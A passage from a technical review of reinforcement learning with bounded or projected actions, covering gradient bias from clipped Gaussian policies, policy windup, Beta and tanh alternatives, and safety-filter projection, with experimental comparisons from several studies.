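With the correct log-probability, a constant reward has no effect on average, because $\nabla_\mu \log \pi(a)$ averages to zero over the policy's own proposals. Over the executed actions, it averages to −8 when the mean is 3. Subtracting a baseline, such as the critic's estimate of the reward, normally reduces only the noise, but here it also reduces the bias. With a perfect baseline, the expected update at mean 1 has the right sign but is too small, at 0.34 instead of 0.5. If the critic is off by 0.1 at mean 3, the false update is still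 about 0.8.

Published accounts of this bias seem to conflict. Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that physical bounds on actions introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, also report an estimation bias. Fujita and Maeda prove that the usual estimator is unbiased. Williams and colleagues cite Chou and colleagues for a narrower claim, that using the clipped action in the gradient estimate causes the bias, which agrees with the calculation above. Lee and colleagues use "boundary action bias" differently, to mean the policy's tendency to sample actions at the limits. They measure it as the share of the Gaussian that lies outside the limits, which can be large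 even when the gradient is unbiased.

Methods with a critic that scores individual actions can have a different mismatch. If the critic learns only from executed actions but the policy update uses its scores for unclipped proposals, those scores can be extrapolations into a region with no data. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) reports that frequent clipping caused this kind of mismatch between a policy's outputs and the critic's targets and made learning unstable.

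### Correcting the gradient

The bias arises because the action and the probability distribution do not match. A learner can also use the executed action, provided that it uses the probabilities of executed actions too. Clipping turns the Gaussian into a mixture: a density between the limits, plus a lump of probability at each limit. Let $\Pi_\theta(x \mid s)$ be the probability that the proposal is at most $x$. Fujita and Maeda replace $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ by

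$$\begin{cases} \nabla_\theta \log \Pi_\theta(\ell \mid s) & \text{if } a \le \ell, \\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } \ell < a < h, \\ \nabla_\theta \log\left(1 - \Pi_\theta(h \mid s)\right) & \text{if } a \ge h. \end{cases}$$

All proposals beyond the same limit now receive the same value. This does not change the expected gradient, because the derivative of the total probability beyond the limit equals the integral of the density's derivative there. The variance cannot increase. In the example at mean 3, each proposal beyond the limit contributes 0.00027, whereas its contribution under the usual estimator is typically about 2, positive or negative. The standard deviation of a single estimate, without a baseline, drops from 2 to about 0.05.

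Fujita and Maeda checked this on a one-step problem by estimating the gradient 10,000 times from batches of five actions. The two estimators had nearly the same average, but Fujita and Maeda's varied less. The difference in variance was smaller when the policy rarely exceeded the limits. The method can be applied separately to each component of an action, as long as the policy draws the components independently. If the reward includes a penalty on the proposed action, the correction is valid only for the later rewards, because the penalty still changes with the proposed action beyond the limit.

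This estimator removes noise but cannot undo windup. At mean 3 the expected gradient is still 0.00003, since that is the true value.

*Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* proposes widening the distribution when the signal is flat. Its rule for one action component is

$$\sigma = \sigma_0\, e^{cH},$$

where $H$ is the second derivative of the critic with respect to the action and $c$ is a positive constant. Near a sharp maximum, $H$ is strongly negative and the policy explores little. Once the mean has drifted to where the critic is constant, $H$ is zero and $\sigma$ rises to $\sigma_0$. If this takes $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 in the example, the gradient at mean 3 becomes about 700 times larger. The rule depends on a critic accurate enough to be flat where the rewards are flat.

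### Policies that stay inside the limits

Another way to avoid clipping is to choose a distribution that never leaves the permitted range. Chou and colleagues proposed the Beta distribution. It draws a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with density

$$\frac{x^{p-1}(1-x)^{q-1}}{B(p,q)}, \qquad \bar a = \ell + (h - \ell)\,x,$$

where $B(p,q)$ makes the total probability 1 and the network outputs the shape parameters $p$ and $q$. If both equal 1, the distribution is uniform. *SOMA* (2026) uses a Beta policy on a four-legged robot that manipulates stacks of objects, on the grounds that a clipped Gaussian piles up probability at the limits and weakens the gradient there. The soft actor-critic algorithm has to differentiate through its random samples, which the standard technique cannot do for the Beta distribution, so Della Libera (2024), in *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization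 Gradients*, substituted implicit derivatives.

A Beta policy has trouble when the best action is at the limit. To place 90% of its actions in the top 5% of the range with $q = 1$, it needs $p = 45$, which leaves very little exploration. A clipped Gaussian with mean 2, by contrast, places 98% of its actions exactly on the limit. Fujita and Maeda raise this objection, and Williams and colleagues repeat it.

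Better results with a Beta policy do not prove that clipping was the problem. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) set the action limits so wide that they had no effect, and Beta policies still behaved better in its example because they weighted the samples more evenly. A Gaussian's log-probability gradient grows without bound in the tails, so a few extreme samples can dominate an update.

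Lee and colleagues keep the Gaussian's shape but cut off its tails and rescale what remains:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\varphi\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}, \qquad \ell \le a \le h.$$

They also confine $\mu$ to the permitted range with a tanh function, which they found can favor interior actions too strongly. In the example with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, only 16% of actions fall in the top 5% of the range. Their final version shrinks $\sigma$ as $\mu$ nears a limit. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.05 in the example would raise the share to 95%.

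### Why tanh squashing does not stop the drift

Soft actor-critic usually passes the Gaussian's output through a tanh function, so that $\bar a = \tanh a$, and adjusts the log-probability to match:

$$\log \bar\pi(\bar a) = \log \pi(a) - \log\left(1 - \tanh^2 a\right).$$

With tanh squashing, different proposals still give different actions, but the slope is $1 - \tanh^2 a$, which is about $4e^{-2a}$ for large $a$. As Williams and colleagues point out, the input can keep growing while the output barely changes. If a larger action always earns more reward, each increase in the mean still raises the reward slightly, so the mean keeps drifting upward.

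Squashing makes recovery easier than clipping does. When tanh replaces the clip in the example, the gradient at mean 3 is 0.016, about 500 times the gradient with clipping, and the mean returns from 3 to 2 in about 280 updates instead of 40,000. At mean 5, however, the tanh gradient falls to 0.0003.

The same loss of signal affects policies without random sampling. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a controller with a tanh output layer that keeps learning in flight. A high learning rate or aggressive exploration can push its weights to values where the tanh's input exceeds about 4.1 and its slope falls below 0.001. The controller then keeps issuing aggressive commands even as the tracking error shrinks. The paper calls this process irreversible. "Very slow to reverse" would be more accurate, since the slope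 never reaches zero, though the difference might not matter in flight. The paper adds a penalty on abrupt changes in the action, which kept the controller out of the flat region.

### A penalty on the excess

Williams and colleagues add a term to the training loss that depends directly on the mean:

$$L(\mu) = w\,\max(|\mu| - 1,\ 0)^2.$$

The penalty is zero while the policy's mean action $\mu$ is within the limits of −1 and 1. Beyond them, it pulls the mean back with a strength of $2w(|\mu| - 1)$, where $w$ is the penalty's weight. At a mean of 3, the pull is $4w$ and the reward's gradient is 0.00003, so the penalty's gradient is larger even when $w$ is small.

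This works like back-calculation. For a mean above the limit, the pull can also be written as

$$-\frac{dL}{d\mu} = 2w\left(\text{clip}(\mu) - \mu\right),$$

which is the delivered value minus the commanded one, multiplied by a gain. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle, feeds the same kind of difference back to an integrator. The factor $2w$ takes the place of $1/T_t$.

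The mean in the example settles where the pull balances the reward's push, at about 1.18 with $w = 1$ and about 1.59 with $w = 0.1$. If the reward reverses while the mean is at 3, a weight of 1 brings the mean back to about 1.2 in roughly ten updates.

Williams and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the penalty weight $w$, doubling it when the average squared excess is more than 1.5 times a target and halving it when that average is less than the target divided by 1.5. The penalty begins when an action reaches 0.9, slightly inside the limit. Because the limits are fixed and known, the learner can compute the penalty and adjust its weight without receiving the executed action.

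| Method | Expected pull on the mean at 3 after the reward reverses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, proposed action recorded | 0.00003 | Almost no signal |
| Clipped-action gradient | 0.00003, with far less noise | The same |
| Standard deviation raised to 1 | 0.023 | Needs an accurate critic |
| Tanh squashing | 0.016 | Weakens as the mean drifts further |
| Penalty of weight $w$ | $4w$ | Someone must set or adapt $w$ |

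### Projection and the lost direction

When actions have several components, a filter can block some directions and leave others free. Suppose the safe set is a half-plane, all actions $b$ with $n^\top b \le c$, where $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points straight out of the set. A proposal outside the set goes to

$$\bar a = a - (n^\top a - c)\,n, \qquad \frac{\partial \bar a}{\partial a} = I - nn^\top.$$

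The matrix on the right, called the Jacobian, gives the change in the executed action for a small change in the proposal. Multiplying it by $n$ gives zero, so moving the proposal straight toward or away from the boundary doesn't change the executed action. Moving the proposal along the boundary moves the executed action by the same amount. The matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that its output covers fewer dimensions than its input.

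Take the drone command of 0.40 radians of roll and 0.10 of pitch. With each angle limited to 0.25, the Jacobian keeps the signal for pitch and removes the one for roll. If pitch were also over its limit, both signals would vanish. With a disk of radius 0.25 as the safe set, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{0.25}{\|a\|}\left(I - nn^\top\right), \qquad n = \frac{a}{\|a\|}.$$

The proposal has a length of 0.41, so the curve also cuts the signal along the boundary to 61%. If the proposal's length grew to 1, only 25% would remain.

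Projection causes action aliasing, where different proposed actions lead to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues show that every proposal on the line extending perpendicularly outward from a boundary point projects to that point. At a corner, a wedge of proposals projects to the same action.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with the filter. In one, the filter is part of the environment, and the learner works with proposed actions throughout. In the other, the filter is the policy's last layer, and the critic rates executed actions. This second setup gives the learner the executed action and the filter's Jacobian, so the filter's changes are no longer hidden from it.

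For a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta(s)$, which always proposes the same action in the same state, the two gradients are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,M(s)\,\nabla_{\bar a} \bar Q(s,\bar a)\right].$$

On the left, $Q$ gives the value of proposed actions. Aliased proposals have equal returns, so an accurate critic is flat in the direction pointing straight out from the safe set, which Markgraf and colleagues call a flat-lining critic. On the right, $\bar Q$ gives the value of executed actions and need not be flat, but the projection's Jacobian $M$ removes the gradient's component in that same direction.

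With perfect critics the two gradients would be equal, by the chain rule. But a learned critic that has to approximate a flat region usually leaves some slope there, which may or may not point the right way. Differentiating through the filter instead multiplies the gradient by the filter's Jacobian, which removes any component along the collapsed direction, however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy.

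They illustrated the problem with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and then improved a single proposed action for 50 steps. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the proposal stayed outside the safe set, and projecting it onto that set would still have missed the best action. With the filter in the policy, the proposal did not improve in the blocked direction, and it also missed the best action. In a navigation task where the best safe action was on the boundary, the version with the filter in the policy got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

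These failures arise during training and do not change the optimum. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values if the safe set is convex.

Given the same starting parameters and data, the two designs make identical updates and produce the same policy for stochastic methods whose critic rates only states, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C). These methods compute an action's advantage from the rewards and the states that follow, which are the same whether the record lists the proposed or the executed action. The proof does not cover PPO, but the reasoning seems to carry over as long as PPO computes its probabilities at the proposed actions. For deterministic methods whose critic rates actions, the updates differ and training may end at different local optima.

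### Which gradients are unbiased

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, had earlier derived the gradients for a projected policy. For a stochastic policy, the correct form is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,\bar a)\right],$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the executed action is than the policy's average. The log-probability must use the proposal, while the advantage may use the executed action. This extends the result for clipping to general projections. A direct derivation runs into trouble because projection piles up probability on the boundary, so Gros and colleagues replaced the projection by a smooth approximation and took the limit. They illustrated the formula on a small system that must stay inside a circle, without a run of the incorrect version for comparison.

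For a deterministic policy, they recommend including $M$ because omitting it generally biases the gradient. In the clipping example, if the critic evaluates executed actions, its slope at the limit is 1 however far beyond the limit the proposal lies. Without $M$, the proposal therefore moves outward at a constant rate, going from 1 to 3 in 20 updates of size 0.1. When the reward reverses, it needs another 20 updates to return. This is much closer to integrator windup than the drift of a clipped Gaussian is. With $M$, the proposal stops at the limit, but a proposal that starts at 3 never moves.

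The biased gradient recovers better here than the unbiased one. That advantage may not hold in a neural network, where an update that has no effect in one state can change the proposed actions in others.

Q-learning has a separate problem. Gros and colleagues show that choosing the action with the highest estimated value and then projecting it can miss the best safe action. Suppose an action with two components has the value

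$$Q(a_1,a_2) = -(a_1-2)^2 - (a_1-2)\,a_2 - a_2^2,$$

and the filter requires $a_1 \le 1$. The highest value overall is at (2, 0), which projects to (1, 0) with a value of −1. The best safe action is (1, 0.5), with a value of −0.75. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the best action within the safe set instead. The critic may also be wrong outside that set, where it has no data. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a permissive filter costs no return, because there the learner's values already include the filter's response to each proposal.

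### Correction penalties

A correction penalty restores the direction that projection removes. For a convex safe set,

$$\nabla_a\, w\|a - \bar a\|^2 = 2w\,(a - \bar a),$$

which points straight out from the safe set. Subtracting the penalty therefore pulls the proposal straight back. For the drone's roll command of 0.40 with a limit of 0.25, the pull is $0.3w$. If the safe set changes with the state, the learner needs the executed action, or the filter's rule, to compute this.

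Markgraf and colleagues compare three places to put the penalty. Designers who keep the filter in the environment usually subtract the penalty from the reward. The critic's value estimates then also reflect later corrections, so the policy can learn to avoid states in which the filter would have to intervene.

Designers who put the filter in the policy often add the penalty to the policy's loss at each step. This gives the policy a direct gradient, but the penalty accounts only for the current correction. The gradient also vanishes at the boundary of the safe set, so it cannot move a proposal into the interior.

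Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic on the penalties alone:

$$Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, w\,\|a_k - \bar a_k\|^2 \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The policy then follows the ordinary critic's gradient, taken through the projection, minus the gradient of $Q_{\text{pen}}$ at the proposed action. This gives a policy with a built-in filter the long-term effect of a reward penalty.

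These penalties need not lower the best return a deterministic policy can achieve, because the policy can propose the best safe action and incur no penalty. A policy that explores at random is penalized whenever a sample crosses the boundary. In the clipping example, a reward penalty with $w = 1$ holds the policy's mean at about 1.05, and the average executed action is 0.83 instead of nearly 1. The policy can close this gap only by exploring less.

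## Training with fixed action limits

The calculation for the clipped Gaussian predicts that a policy will push its mean past a limit whenever acting at that limit earns the most reward. Trained networks sometimes do this, but there is less evidence that it harms them.

### The space shuttle experiment

Williams and colleagues tested their anti-windup penalty on a simulated space shuttle gliding back to Earth. The policy had to reach the highest possible latitude and end at a height of about 24 kilometers, a speed of 762 meters per second and a descent angle of 5 degrees, without overheating the wing. It received all of its reward at the end of the flight.

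In the main version, every 2 to 30 seconds the policy chose how long the next stretch would last and how fast the vertical and horizontal flight angles should change at its start and end. Each of these five numbers had fixed limits. A tracking controller then calculated the angle of attack and the bank angle, which the simulator clipped again. The team used PPO from Stable-Baselines3, so by default the clipping was not reported to the policy or the learning algorithm.

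The first two rows of the table differ only in the anti-windup term. The latitude comes from one standard start, and the other two results come from 1,000 randomly varied starts.

| What the policy commanded | Anti-windup term | Latitude reached | Average return | Misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-angle rates, variable duration | Yes | 29.96° | 34.67 | 0 |
| Flight-angle rates, variable duration | No | 24.72° | 28.65 | 7 |
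| Angle of attack and bank, variable duration | Yes | 31.05° | 35.26 | 0 |
| Flight-angle rates, every 4 seconds | Yes | 27.96° | 28.94 | 955 |
| Angle of attack and bank, every 2 seconds | No | 26.39° | 29.38 | 21 |

A conventional trajectory optimizer reached a latitude of 32.19 degrees from the standard start. The policy with the term reached 93% of that and the policy without it reached 77%, so the policy without the term had clearly not found the best way to fly. The higher return is not separate evidence of this, because the return consists mostly of the latitude.

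Williams and colleagues report one training curve per variant and no repeated runs. The 1,000 starts test how well a single trained policy copes with different conditions, but not how much the result would change if it were retrained. Other design choices also mattered a great deal. With a fixed duration of 4 seconds, a policy trained with the term had almost the same return as the policy without it and missed the target 955 times.

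Without the term, the mean action moved past the limit in several parts of the flight during training and never came back. The paper describes this drift only briefly, with no plot and no figures for how far the mean moved. The experiment makes harm from windup plausible, but a single pair of runs cannot establish how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

### Comparing policy types

Other experiments include many more runs but give less direct evidence of drift. Chou and colleagues found in 2017 that Beta policies learned faster and scored higher than Gaussian ones on simulated control tasks, with both an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm. Della Libera later tested soft actor-critic on four simulated tasks and found that a Beta policy did better than a plain Gaussian but only about as well as a Gaussian squashed by tanh. This suggests that staying inside the limits matters more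 than the shape of the Beta distribution.

Fujita and Maeda kept the clipped Gaussian and changed only the gradient estimator. They compared their clipped-action estimator with the usual one on ten simulated tasks, running each combination of task, algorithm and estimator 50 times for a million steps. They measured the area under the learning curve, which increases with both faster learning and a higher final return. Based on their p-values and significance threshold of 0.025, their estimator improved results on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, a related algorithm. (They report three and seven in the text, which does not match these p-values.) Among the long tasks, the gains were largest on a simulated humanoid trained for ten million steps, where the average score rose from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO.

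The two estimators treat proposals inside the limits identically, so these gains mean that many proposals fell outside. That could happen without the policy's mean drifting. The humanoid's limits are −0.4 and 0.4, and a Gaussian centered at zero with a standard deviation of 1 would place 69% of its proposals beyond them. Since both estimators have the same expected gradient, the experiment measures how much the extra noise hurts learning and does not show whether any policy wound up.

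In a 2026 comparison, Kushwaha and Biron replaced the Beta distribution in their PPO policies with a clipped Gaussian and trained five runs per task. The learning algorithm recorded the proposed actions.

| Task | Return with Beta | Return with clipped Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 136 | 58 |
| CartPole, tracking | 138 | 135 |
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 219 | 196 |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 229 | 226 |
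| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 220 | 223 |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 209 | 213 |
| Walker | 561 | 654 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,079 | −54 |

CartPole is a cart that balances a pole, and Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated walking and running robots. On CartPole balancing, one of the five Gaussian runs broke a safety constraint in every test episode. The average over all five runs was 47% of episodes, so the other four averaged about 34%. None of the Beta runs broke a constraint on this task.

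The large drop on HalfCheetah is harder to interpret. The Beta runs had a standard deviation of 1,162 around their mean of 1,079, so one or two good runs may account for much of the difference. Because runs can vary this much, a single pair, like the one in the shuttle experiment, can establish little.

Kushwaha and Biron report that the Gaussian policy's mean saturated on the walking and running robots. On Walker, however, the Gaussian policy had a slightly higher return than the Beta policy, so a saturated mean does not always go with a lower return. Both policies did poorly on Walker compared with SAC, which reached 2,540 with the same safety filter.

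It is also unclear why performance on CartPole balancing fell so much. A policy stuck at its limits cannot make the small corrections that balancing needs, but the tracking task needs them too and lost only three points. A safety filter with a state-dependent safe set was active in all these runs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fixed limits.

Policies that saturate the actuators can also cause problems outside the policy. Kushwaha and Biron found the lowest coverage on these policies, even with the rebuilt filter models.

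### When the limit is the best action

A policy may also propose extreme actions because they are the best ones available. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) connects this to the classical result in control theory that bang-bang controllers, which switch between the two ends of their range, are optimal for many problems.

The result applies when the action enters the system's equation linearly and lies between −1 and 1. Let $k$ be the rate at which one unit of action improves the future, and let $c(a)$ be the cost of the action itself. At every moment the best action maximizes

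$$k\,a - c(a), \qquad -1 \le a \le 1.$$

If actions carry no penalty, the objective is a straight line in $a$, so the best action is at one end of the range unless $k$ is zero. If the penalty is $|a|$, as with fuel, the best action is zero for $k$ between −1 and 1 and at one end of the range otherwise. If the penalty is $a^2$, as with energy, the best action is $k/2$, clipped to the range. For $k = 0.6$, the best actions in these three cases are 1, 0 and 0.3. For $k = 3$, all three are 1.

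Many standard tasks score only the robot's state, so the theory predicts extreme actions there. Seyde and colleagues tested this by replacing the Gaussian policy with one that can choose only the minimum or maximum of each action component. They used four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The restricted policies generally did about as well as the Gaussian ones, with exceptions such as SAC on the CartPole tasks and tasks with a penalty on actions.

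The ordinary Gaussian policies also became nearly bang-bang on several tasks, most clearly on a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot finger that spins an object. On CartPole, the policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to keep it balanced, so it could still choose mild actions when they were needed. The reward on this task penalized large actions, which helps explain why the policy used small ones.

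Seyde and colleagues also trained one Gaussian and one bang-bang student to imitate a finished Gaussian policy, which separated the final behavior from the exploration that led to it. The bang-bang student did about as well as the Gaussian student on every task except the humanoid. The original policies could therefore have lost little by using only extreme actions.

These findings give a strong reason not to treat every saturated policy as a failure. They do not rule out windup, because they concern only the executed actions, which are the same no matter how far the mean is past the limit. Tasks whose best action is at the limit are also the ones where the mean of a clipped Gaussian tends to drift.

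Even when extreme actions are optimal in simulation, engineers may want to avoid them on a real robot because they use energy and wear out the hardware. Penalizing action size reduces extreme actions, but it can also interfere with learning. In tasks with rare rewards, Gaussian policies trained with this penalty learned to reduce it instead of exploring, and their return went to zero. The bang-bang policies solved the same tasks because they could not reduce the penalty. A penalty that begins only near the limit, like the one in the shuttle experiment, avoids most of this problem because it doesn't apply to moderate actions.

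### Telling windup from a sound preference

The two explanations can both be true of the same run. Early in training, the limit may be the best action in some state, and the mean moves past it. Later, when the policy has improved in other states, a milder action may become better in that state, and the drift does harm only if the mean can no longer move back inside the limit.

A simple first check is to record the policy's mean action before clipping, along with the standard deviation. A policy that rightly favors the limit can have a mean somewhat beyond it while exploring, but a mean that lies many standard deviations outside the limit and keeps moving is more suspicious.

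Reversing the objective is a more decisive test. Researchers could train a policy until its return levels off, change the reward so that the opposite limit is best, and count the updates the mean needs to return to the allowed range. In the one-state example with limits of −1 and 1, the gradient's size depends only on the mean and the standard deviation. If the standard deviation stays fixed and the new reward is as strong as the old one, the mean therefore needs exactly as many updates to return to the range as it took to move from the limit to its final position outside.

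If the distribution has narrowed by the time the reward reverses, the policy can take far longer to recover. A recovery much slower than the original drift would therefore suggest windup, whereas a policy whose mean is still at the limit should recover quickly.

Recovery would be less regular with sampled data. At a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one proposal in 32,000 falls inside the limit. An algorithm that collects 2,048 steps per batch would get about one useful proposal every fifteen batches if every step were in this state. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a Gaussian will eventually produce such a sample, but learning can be very slow until it does.

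A slow recovery could have other causes, such as a critic that still predicts the old rewards, so the test needs comparison runs that start from the same trained policy. In one, the researchers would first use a penalty to bring the mean back to the limit. In another, they would restore the original standard deviation. If both recover quickly and the unchanged policy does not, the delay comes from the mean's distance from the limit and the narrow distribution.

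Williams and colleagues, Seyde and colleagues, and Kushwaha and Biron all trained each policy on a fixed objective, so their results contain no recovery times. The closest experiment is Fujita and Maeda's one-step problem, in which the best action was zero and the policy's mean started at various distances from zero. The policy learned more slowly with the usual estimator than with the clipped-action one, and the gap tended to be wider when the mean started further away. Fujita and Maeda chose these starting points, so the experiment tests recovery but doesn't show that training would have led a policy to them.

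### Learning an anti-windup gain

If windup in a classical controller is well understood, a learning algorithm might simply learn the correction. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, tried this with a controller that computes its command as

$$v = k_p e + k_i I + \rho W.$$

As before, $e$ is the tracking error and $I$ is its running sum. $W$ is the running sum of $u - v$, the delivered input minus the command, multiplied by the length of the time step. The gain $\rho$ sets the strength of the anti-windup correction. The learning algorithm treats all three gains as the weights of a very small neural network and adjusts them using a critic. This limit is not silent, because the controller receives $W$ and the algorithm records the delivered input.

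The algorithm can improve $\rho$ only if a change in it would affect the delivered input:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \rho} = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } v \text{ is inside the limits}, \\ 0 & \text{if } v \text{ is outside}. \end{cases}$$

If the actuator never saturates during training, $W$ is always zero and the gain $\rho$ keeps its starting value. The derivative is also zero during saturation, because a small change in the command does not reach the system. Training therefore adjusts $\rho$ only through the steps after saturation, when the command is back inside the limits but $W$ still reflects the shortfall.

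Suppose $\rho$ starts at zero and the command is 2 for one second while the actuator delivers 1. $W$ is then −1, and every later step inside the limits contributes to learning $\rho$. A training run without that second would contribute nothing to learning it.

Lawrence and colleagues therefore made sure the actuator saturated. In a simulated process, the target moved from 1 to 1.5 and back at varying times, and in about one in ten episodes it moved to 3 instead. They set the initial $k_p$ and $k_i$ with a standard tuning rule. Training left $k_p$ almost unchanged but adjusted $k_i$ and $\rho$ considerably, and the controller tracked its target more smoothly than with the initial gains.

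The same limitation applies to a larger network that receives past corrections as an input. If its actions never reach the limit during training, that input is always zero, so the weights attached to it get no gradient from the reward. Giving a policy information about clipping therefore helps little unless clipping also occurs during training.

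## Training with action projection

A safety filter that projects actions onto a safe set can block a different part of the action range in each state, and sometimes most of it, whereas a fixed action limit always blocks the same part. In most experiments with such a filter, the policy still learns its task, but in some training runs it never starts learning. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for actions the filter has to correct, which can lower the return if the penalty's weight is wrong.

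### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues tested their theory of action aliasing on four simulated tasks. In the first two, the policy had to balance a pendulum upright and hold a quadrotor, confined to a vertical plane, in position. In the third, it had to steer a small robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which was always in the robot's way. In the fourth, an energy task, it ran a building's battery and heat pump to keep the indoor temperature near a set point at low electricity cost.

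The experiments used two algorithms, TD3 and A2C. TD3 trains a deterministic policy with a critic that estimates the value of actions, while A2C samples its actions and has a critic that estimates only the value of states. Each version had seven training runs, and each trained policy was tested with ten random seeds.

For TD3, moving the filter from the environment into the policy changes both the action the critic rates and the gradient, so comparing the two setups cannot show which change caused a difference in results.

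The table gives TD3's average returns, which are all negative, so values closer to zero are better. The distance loss adds the squared correction to the policy's loss at each step, and the penalty critic estimates the sum of future corrections. For each remedy, the table shows the best result from weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
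|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, training worked better with the filter in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the low averages with the filter in the policy to several runs that did not converge, though they do not say how many. They saw no such runs with the filter in the environment. This fits their prediction that aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy.

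Both remedies raised the returns of the policy version on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of them matched or beat the environment version with its penalty on every task. The distance loss did best on navigation, where the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, which Markgraf and colleagues attribute to its ability to move proposals into the interior of the set.

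The comparison somewhat favors the remedies, because each remedy's result is the best of four weights by final return, while the versions without a remedy had only one setting. This could explain the reward penalty's small improvement in return on navigation, from −34.2 to −32.7, especially since returns there had a standard deviation of about 20.

Putting the filter in the policy also made training much slower, while a reward penalty added no measurable time. With the filter, ten thousand steps took about 3.6 times as long on navigation, 6 times as long on the pendulum and 12 times as long on the other two tasks. The navigation filter only has to keep one action inside a given set. The other filters have to keep the whole set of states the system could reach next inside a safe region, which is a harder problem to solve and differentiate.

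For A2C without remedies, the two versions had identical returns on all four tasks, as the theory predicts for a critic that rates only states. But with the filter in the environment, A2C still failed badly on the pendulum, with a return of −177 and about 170 corrections per episode. Applying the distance loss to the mean of the policy's distribution raised the return to between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four loss weights, so A2C could learn the task once the loss pulled its proposals back toward the safe set.

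### Runs that never learned

Kushwaha and Biron saw an even clearer failure when they trained SAC with their Koopman filter in the environment and the critic learned the value of proposed actions. They trained ten policies on CartPole, five to balance the pole and five to track a moving target. Four of the ten never learned, with final returns between 8 and 32, while the other six reached about 136.

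They then compared a stalled run, in which the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, with a healthy one. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range in the stalled run, compared with 1.14 in the healthy run. A policy trained with such a flat critic gets almost no gradient, so it keeps proposing much the same actions and collects little new information.

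The critic's flat estimates were correct for the 55% of proposals that had identical results, but they were also flat for the other 45%, which led to different executed actions. Either these actions were all about equally bad for a policy that could not yet balance the pole, or the critic had failed to learn the difference. Comparing its estimates with the actual returns could show which is true, but the study reports no such comparison. The stall therefore shows that the learning signal disappeared, but not necessarily that the critic credited the wrong action.

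The critic's learning rate may have contributed. On CartPole it was 0.0225, more than twenty times the rate on the quadrotor tasks. A critic that changes this fast could settle on a flat estimate before training has covered enough of the range, although Kushwaha and Biron did not test this.

Their remedy was a correction penalty in the reward that the critic learns from:

$$r' = r - w \left\|\frac{a - \bar a}{\Delta}\right\|^2,$$

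where $\Delta$ is half the width of the action range, separately for each component. Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the filter maps every proposal above −0.1 to −0.1, which is 55% of the range. With $w = 0.3$, a proposal of 1 then costs $0.3 \cdot 1.1^2 = 0.36$, and the cost falls to zero as the proposal approaches −0.1. The critic now has a slope to learn across the region where the task reward is flat.

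With this weight, all four stalled runs recovered to returns between 134 and 137, and the healthy runs did not get worse. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially. Kushwaha and Biron chose the weight using CartPole itself, so the perfect recovery there may be slightly optimistic. But the remedy acts on the fault they had measured, so a lucky result is less likely.

With the penalty in place, training through the filter cost little return. Plain SAC, trained and tested without a filter, is the natural comparison.

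| Task | SAC with filter and penalty | Plain SAC | Episodes in which plain SAC broke a constraint the filter enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 136 | 137 | 32% |
| CartPole, tracking | 136 | 141 | 58% |
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 218 | 218 | 0% |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 214 | 220 | 39% |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 223 | 222 | 3% |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 213 | 212 | 2% |

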